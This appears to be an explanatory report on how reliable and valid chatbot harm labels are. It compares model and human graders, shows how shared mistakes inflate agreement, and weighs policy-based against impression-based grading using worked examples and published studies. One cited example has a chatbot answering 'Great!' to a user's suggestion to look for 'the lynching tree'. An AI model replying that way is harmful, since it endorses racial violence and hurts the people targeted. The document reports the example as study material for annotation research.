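Models can agree closely with people when the question is narrow enough. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked 100 of the accuracy labels against human ones and found 95% to 96% agreement, with a kappa of at least 0.90. The grading model had a reference answer to compare each response with, which made the task much easier than judging harm. For labels recording whether a model had complied or refused, and why, agreement with people was 85% and kappa was just over 0.7.

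The broadest comparison with newer models is an autumn 2026 study by Nakamura and colleagues, which included their experiment with clearer instructions. The study used classification tasks from 14 political science papers, with 100 texts for each. Thirteen models and the three researchers labelled every text separately, using the same instructions. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in May 2024, to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, released in February and April 2026. The study did not include any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or any task about harmful AI responses.

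On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed with each other most, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B had an average alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. So recent models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other, even on tasks where that agreement was low. The researchers had deliberately avoided training or discussion, so that they would know no more than the models did. A calibrated team would have agreed more, giving the models a higher standard to match.

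The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that people did. On the tasks with higher human agreement, the published figures imply that two randomly chosen models disagreed on about 8% of the texts that the researchers had labelled unanimously and about 27% of the texts that the researchers had disagreed on. The gap was nearly as large on the other tasks. When the researchers made small changes to the prompt, most models were also more likely to change their labels on the disputed texts than on the others.

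Crowdworkers also disagreed more on texts the models disagreed on, even though they hadn't seen the models' labels. To find hard cases without having people review every response, a developer could have several models label a large set and send people only the responses the models disagree on.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement, and their results with rewritten instructions support this. The new instructions helped people agree with each other and raised most recent models' agreement with the researchers, in several cases to an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the clearer instructions, perhaps because these were longer and more complicated. A policy that helps a strong model grade could therefore make a small model grade worse.

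### Why models aren't independent witnesses

Agreement between model graders may be much weaker evidence that a label is correct than agreement between independent graders, because companies train the models on much of the same text from the internet. Some models also learn from labels that another model helped to produce, as GPT-4 did for *PKU-SafeRLHF*. If that material contains a mistaken idea about what is dangerous, several models may learn it and agree on the wrong label.

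Suppose two model graders each give the wrong label to 10% of responses. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about only 1% of responses. The more mistakes they share, the more they agree, and the less their agreement is worth:

| Both wrong about the same response | How often they agree | How often the agreed label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of responses | 82% | 98.8% |
| 5% of responses | 90% | 94.4% |
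| 10% of responses | 100% | 90.0% |

In the last row, the graders agree on everything, and the second grader adds no information. A developer who looked only at the middle column would prefer this pair to the others.

It is hard to tell from these studies how often real model graders make the same mistakes. Zhang and colleagues compared the values that the twelve models expressed when answering the difficult messages. Models from the same company tended to favour the same values, while the values that Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet expressed had little relation to each other. These results are about answering rather than grading, but they are a reason to choose graders from different companies.

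Shared training doesn't guarantee agreement. Oesterling and colleagues found that models from the same family disagreed on at least 10% of safety labels. OpenAI trains its models to follow one Model Spec, yet Zhang and colleagues found more than 26,000 scenarios in which those models responded very differently from one another.

The texts that divide models overlap with those that divide people, which suggests that models often agree because a text is clear, and not only because they were trained alike. But people's labels also reflect shared assumptions, and models learn from what people write. When models and people all agree on a text, it may be easy to judge, or they may all be misreading it in the same way.

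Sending people only the responses the models disagree on would therefore miss mistakes the models share. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people also label a small random sample before relying on disagreement between models to choose further cases. For a safety policy, that sample should include plenty of responses that every model labelled "safe", since nobody would otherwise check them.

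## Whether higher agreement means better judgments

Suppose a company introduces a harm policy, and agreement between its graders rises from 68% to 94%. Its labels have become more reliable, because a second grader is more likely to give the same label as the first. But they haven't necessarily become more valid, meaning better at capturing what the developer wants, because the graders can all make the same mistake.

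### Three standards for a correct label

A developer could want a harmlessness label to apply the company's policy correctly, to match what people consider harmful, or to reflect actual harm, such as injuries the response would help cause. One label can meet some of these standards and fail others.

If the company deleted the exception for safety information, a grader who labeled the painkiller answer "harmful" would be applying the policy correctly. But the label wouldn't match public opinion if most people would call the answer harmless, and it would be wrong about actual harm if the answer led more people to seek hospital treatment than it helped to injure themselves. Public opinion can also be wrong about harm. Many people might approve of an answer that told someone to vomit after an overdose, which doctors generally advise against.

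Agreement is mainly evidence of whether graders applied the policy correctly. If a policy gives one clear verdict and two graders disagree, at least one of them made a mistake. Röttger and colleagues therefore call agreement a useful but noisy measure of quality when graders follow guidelines. When graders give personal views, agreement can at best measure how subjective the task is.

But graders who agree may have misread the policy in the same way. Clause 2 of the painkiller policy covers responses that tell "a particular person" what dose to take. If every grader thought this meant a person mentioned by name, they would all pass a response telling an anonymous user to double the dose. They would agree perfectly on a label that is wrong even by the policy's own standard.

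Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue that labelling is a form of measurement and needs the same checks as other measurements. They reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation projects. In their framework, which comes from the social sciences, a team first defines a concept, then builds an instrument to measure it, then applies the instrument to each item. For harmlessness labels, the instrument could be a written policy. A bad definition of harm or a missing exception in the policy affects all the graders who share it equally, so comparing their labels mainly tests the last step.

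### Five impressions against a flawed rule

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Suppose every response is either harmful or harmless in fact, and that graders who judge by overall impression are each right 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, so one grader's mistake makes another's no more likely. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

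A second team follows a policy and applies it correctly 97% of the time, also with independent mistakes. Two of these graders agree on about 94% of responses:

0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.94

However, the policy itself gives the wrong verdict on 10% of responses. On those, a grader gets the right label only by misapplying the policy. One policy grader is therefore right about 88% of the time:

0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.03 ≈ 0.88

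If the company collects one label per response, it should use the policy, since policy graders are right 88% of the time and impression graders 80%. If it collects five labels and takes the majority, impression grading is better. A majority of five impression graders is right 94% of the time, because three or more of them seldom make a mistake on the same response. A majority of five policy graders is right only 90% of the time, because voting removes nearly all their slips but not the mistakes in the rule. With three labels per response, the two methods are almost equal at about 90%.

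The 94% agreement between policy graders would be the same whether the policy were wrong on 1% of responses or on half of them. With these numbers, the policy does better than a single impression if it is wrong on fewer than about 18% of responses, and better than five impressions if it is wrong on fewer than about 6%.

The impression graders did well in this example because their mistakes were assumed to be independent. That assumption is generous, since people who grew up with the same news and prejudices will often have the same wrong impression. Suppose instead that most people are misled on 10% of responses, so that each grader has only a 20% chance of judging those correctly. On the rest, each grader is right about 87% of the time, which keeps overall accuracy at 80%. The table also shows the results if 20% of responses mislead people in this way.

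| Graders | Two graders agree | One grader is right | A majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions, independent mistakes | 68% | 80% | 94% |
| Impressions, 10% of responses mislead most people | 76% | 80% | 89% |
| Impressions, 20% of responses mislead most people | 86% | 80% | 81% |
| Policy that is wrong on 10% of responses | 94% | 88% | 90% |

Individual graders are equally accurate across the first three rows, but as they share more of their mistakes, they agree more and the majority is right less often. When 10% of responses are misleading, the majority of five impressions is right slightly less often than the majority of five policy labels, and in the next row it is right much less often.

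Training a reward model on thousands of labels can average out independent mistakes, so a developer who can afford only one label per response may still get some of the benefit of voting. This averaging probably happened with Anthropic's 2022 data.

### Simulated coders who make the same mistakes

Oschatz and colleagues, whose simulation led them to recommend an alpha of at least 0.8, also compared different kinds of mistakes. They ran 63,000 simulations, each with 1,000 documents and five graders. Each document had three features that influenced its true label. In a third of the runs, all five graders made random mistakes, as tired people might. In another third, each grader consistently gave some features too much or too little weight, but these biases differed between graders. In the rest, all five had the same bias.

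When all the graders had the same bias, their labels were less accurate at every level of alpha, and a test of agreement would not have detected the problem. When the graders had different biases that cancelled out, their labels were more accurate than labels with the same alpha from graders who made random mistakes.

The result about shared biases is partly built into the simulation, since alpha compares graders only with each other and can't detect a mistake that everyone makes. A simulation also can't show how often real graders share a bias. The researchers suggest that unclear guidelines, poor training and shared ways of interpreting a text could cause shared biases. They recommend that a team that suspects its graders share political leanings add people whose leanings would cancel these out. That would probably lower agreement but improve the combined labels.

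Some teams keep only the items on which every grader agreed, hoping these labels are the most trustworthy. In the simulation, this was a worse way to prepare training data than taking a majority vote or having one grader label each document. Keeping only unanimous items removes the hard cases from both the training data and the test data, so a classifier looks better than it is. When graders shared a bias and alpha was 0.4, the classifier's measured F1 was on average 0.15 to 0.2 higher than its true F1, and in some runs the gap reached 0.5.

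Testing on labels from the same source creates a similar problem even if nobody discards the hard cases. In the worked example, a classifier that learned the flawed policy perfectly would match 97% of a policy grader's labels, but it would be right about only 90% of responses.

### Twitter's policy against a bare question

The closest experiment used political posts rather than harmful ones. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) told US crowdworkers that they were moderating a real website that was banning all political content. Each person judged ten tweets from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. One group answered "Is this political?", while another applied Twitter's official policy on political content.

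The researchers scored 468 people against expert labels. People given the policy raised fewer false alarms than people given the bare question (precision of 0.79 versus 0.73) but missed slightly more political posts (recall of 0.67 versus 0.69). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.73 with the policy and 0.71 with the bare question. In the researchers' model of whether each decision was correct, no effect of the policy was statistically significant at the 5% level.

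The "experts" were two members of the research team, who used a definition from political communication research instead of the bare question or Twitter's policy. A participant who applied Twitter's policy perfectly could therefore lose points wherever it differed from the experts' definition.

For example, one tweet reported that the comedian Kathy Griffin had praised Colin Kaepernick for his "activism". Kaepernick is the American football player who knelt during the national anthem to protest against racism. The experts labelled the tweet as not political. A participant who called it political was wrong by the academic definition, but hardly by the ordinary meaning of the word.

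The experts' agreement doesn't show which definition was better. They agreed on 76% of a first batch of tweets, discussed their differences, and then agreed on 91% of a second batch, with a kappa of 0.81. This shows they had come to interpret the academic definition in a similar way. They then divided the remaining 80% of the tweets between them, so most of the reference labels came from only one expert each.

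The researchers also combined the votes of small teams, which could have tested whether voting helps impression graders more than policy graders, but the results are hard to interpret. Under one method, a single vote for "political" was enough to label a post political, so teams should have found more of the political posts than individuals did. Yet the reported recall for the bare question fell from 0.69 to 0.41. The number of participants is also puzzling, because the researchers recruited 627 people and excluded 190 who refused consent, which leaves 437 even before other exclusions, but the reported number is 468.

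The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way, though it suggests that a real company's policy may bring people only slightly closer to an outside standard. A policy can raise agreement much more if it leads everyone to judge the hard cases the same way, whether or not those judgments match the outside standard.

### Agreement that hides a close call

Some researchers object to making agreement a goal. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Aroyo and Welty describe how annotators label relations in text, such as which drug treats which disease. They argue that increasingly precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because annotators have to make choices they may not agree with. They call this "perfuming the agreement scores".

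In one of their examples, the guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label a sentence about a woman who had left the capital to escape its chaos as if it placed her in the capital. Everyone who followed the guidelines would agree, although on a natural reading she was somewhere else. This example shows that a rule can produce agreement on a doubtful answer, but not how often that happens.

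Aroyo and Welty also object that the disagreement was useful. In their experiments, annotators split on vague sentences and agreed on clear ones, so a split was a sign that a sentence was hard to interpret. Similarly, if 20 graders split evenly on whether the exact toxic dose in the painkiller answer is "general" information, a developer can see that it's a close call. If the company then adds a sentence about exact doses to its policy and all 20 say "harmless", the labels no longer show that the call was close.

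Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about chatbot safety in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*. They argue that pushing people towards consensus on topics that naturally divide them "does not produce more 'correct' assessments of safety". Their evidence comes from DICES, the dataset of 350 conversations in which the annotators' majority vote was often "safe" when the expert label was "unsafe". Wang and colleagues left out 19 annotators whose work looked careless and compared the other 104 with the experts. Agreement between the two groups, measured with a version of kappa for comparing groups, was just 0.20.

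Agreement between the groups was lowest, at 0.13, on whether a response broke the company's guidelines on polarizing topics and endorsements. The two groups flagged such violations about equally often, but mostly in different conversations. Wang and colleagues say the groups differ because the experts know the company's policies and the reasons behind them, while the annotators know from their own lives what hurts people.

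In one conversation, a user planned to set off fireworks on the Fourth of July, and the chatbot responded cheerfully. The experts labelled this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods, although the law varies between American states. They may have applied a company rule correctly, while annotators who considered the chat harmless may have judged it as most people would. The two groups were probably using different standards, so their low agreement doesn't show which was better at recognising harm.

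The most detailed version of the criticism, in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), concerns AI models. The paper uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model applies only one of a word's several legitimate meanings, without the discussion through which people normally work out what the word should mean. In 2023, for instance, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case under that rule, but nobody could tell that from a model's "yes" or "no".

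Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which several AI judges applied principles from Anthropic's constitution. The judges disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of scenarios. The original researchers treated this disagreement as a problem to fix, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the principle leaves open a choice on which reasonable people differ. They argue that agreement might have been worse, because people would then have mistaken one defensible reading for the only one.

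This criticism also affects how developers score their graders. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have more than one correct rating when the criteria are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. If the reference set allows only one label, a grader who gives another defensible label counts as wrong. A developer could let people mark both labels as defensible, then score graders only on the responses where one label is clearly right. The marked responses would still be a useful record of close calls.

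### What a rule offers even when it is imperfect

A developer can't leave every question open. When someone asks about a toxic dose, the chatbot has to either give the number or withhold it, and the reward model has to score one of those answers higher. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful. They note that institutions settle meanings all the time, but usually through procedures with identifiable authors and reasons that others can trace, contest and appeal.

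A written policy can have those features, but a set of labels based on impressions can't. If graders apply the painkiller policy without its exception, a doctor who reads it can see the problem and object to clause 1. If five graders judge the answer by instinct, each also relies on some meaning of "harmful", but nobody knows which. A majority vote then also hides any disagreement between them. The criticism of forced agreement therefore applies at least as strongly to impressions once a developer reduces them to one label. The policy has this advantage only if people outside the policy team can read it and someone responds to their objections.

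Rules also help graders treat like cases alike. In the worked example with independent mistakes, two graders going by impression would label the same response differently 32% of the time, compared with 6% for two graders following the policy. If the labels decide which posts stay online, two people who wrote the same thing should get the same result whoever grades their posts, even if the rule is debatable.

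A written policy treats different cases alike by ignoring some of their differences, which can be unfair. Its mistakes are concentrated in the cases where its wording is wrong, while independent graders' mistakes are scattered across many kinds of response. For example, if a policy bans all mention of toxic doses, its errors might all affect people asking about overdoses, who could be among those most in need of an answer.

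Impressions can also be unfair to a whole group. Röttger and colleagues cite a finding by Sap and colleagues that annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These annotators could agree with each other and still consistently misjudge the same speakers. Carefully worded prompts reduced the racial bias but didn't eliminate it, so instructions can partly correct a prejudice that graders share.

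Once someone has found a mistake in a policy, it is also easier to correct than a mistaken impression that most people share, because no equivalent edit exists for the impression. If the company in the worked example rewrote a clause and halved the share of responses on which its policy was wrong, a single policy grader would be right 92% of the time instead of 88%. A majority of five policy graders would be right 95% of the time, slightly more often than a majority of the five independent impression graders.

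But someone has to find the mistake first, and the usual methods for making policies clearer don't include a check for it. The training method for CoPE, for example, works just as well with an unwise policy.

### Checking labels against more than agreement

Harvey and colleagues recommend borrowing tests of validity from measurement theory. A policy has content validity if it covers all the important parts of the concept of harm. Sparrow's catch-all rule tested this, because it turned up harms that the specific rules had missed. Labels have convergent validity if they match other good measures of harm. They have discriminant validity if they don't depend on things that aren't harm, such as spelling, dialect or length. A team could test this by rewriting some responses in another dialect without changing the meaning and checking whether the labels change. Labels have predictive validity if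 they predict later outcomes, such as injuries.

One way to start without much work is to look for responses on which the policy and people's impressions conflict. The team labels a sample under the policy and has different people label the same responses by impression. Reviewers then study the conflicts, preferably without knowing which method produced which label. In the worked example with independent mistakes, the majority labels from the two methods would conflict on about 15% of responses. The policy label would be wrong in nearly two thirds of these conflicts, and the conflicts would include 94% of all the responses with wrong policy labels. With one impression per response instead of five, reviewers would have to study 26% of the sample and would find 80% of the wrong policy labels.

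Platforms already have some material for this, such as automated removals that human moderators reversed. Model graders could supply more impressions at low cost, but they may share mistakes with each other or with the people who wrote the policy. If everyone, including the policy's writer, is too nervous about toxic doses, the policy and the impressions will agree, and this test won't reveal the problem. Reviewers should therefore also study a random sample of the responses on which the two methods agree.

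Outside experts can help if they judge the response itself and not just its fit with the policy. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, a 2026 paper on medical AI, a second radiologist labelled 865 possible answers to medical questions without seeing the original labels. The two readers agreed on 79.4% of the labels for unsafe answers and 59.8% of those for high-risk ones. The paper presents this as evidence that another specialist can reproduce the labels, but that overstates the result for the high-risk label, since coin tosses would match about half the time. The second radiologist also used the same written rules, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the rules identify dangerous answers.

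A company could instead test the painkiller policy by asking a poisons specialist which answers would worry them and why, before showing them the policy. The specialist might point out that an answer gives the right dose for healthy adults but not for people with liver disease, a distinction missing from the policy.

Experts' knowledge can also lead them to make mistakes. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts often marked a relation between two terms because they knew it to be true, even if the sentence didn't express it. Crowdworkers read more literally and scored slightly higher overall, at 81% compared with 79%. A poisons specialist might likewise understand a badly worded warning that would confuse a frightened parent.

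People whom a response might hurt can recognise harms that others overlook. Wang and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied "Great!" Among Black annotators, 71% called this unsafe, compared with 44% of white annotators. The expert label was also "unsafe", which a majority vote among white annotators would have missed.

Members of a community sometimes know facts that trained outsiders don't, so such differences might not be only differences of opinion. Wang and colleagues cite a project on Twitter images in which community members spotted gang-related objects that specially trained social work students had missed. Annotators' reasons can be as useful as their labels. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues found that people explaining their safety judgments of AI-generated images drew on personal, social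 and cultural ideas of harm as well as the developers' categories.

A company with users in many countries needs harm labels from people in more than one of them. For *DiaSafety-CC* (2025), Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar had people from Nigeria and India relabel chatbot conversations that Western annotators had already labelled. If a company does the same and the new labels differ, it learns that its original labels don't represent everyone's view of harm. It still has to find out whether the groups disagree about what the consequences would be or about how much they matter.

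Evidence of what responses led to would be the most direct test of whether labels track actual harm, but it is the hardest to get. A company rarely learns what someone did after reading a response, and serious harm is probably rare. If one painkiller answer in 10,000 led to an injury, the company would have to follow up 30,000 conversations to expect three cases. It would also need to know what those three people would have done without the answer, since the same dose may appear on a hospital's website.

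A smaller experiment could still test the reasoning behind a clause. The exception in the painkiller policy assumes that safety information leads people to get help. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read an answer that either includes or omits the toxic dose, then ask what they would do for a friend who had taken 20 tablets and felt fine. If more of those who saw the dose said they would call for help at once, that would support the exception. But the volunteers wouldn't be in crisis, so the experiment couldn't measure how often knowing the dose would help someone injure themselves, which is the risk clause 1 is meant to prevent.
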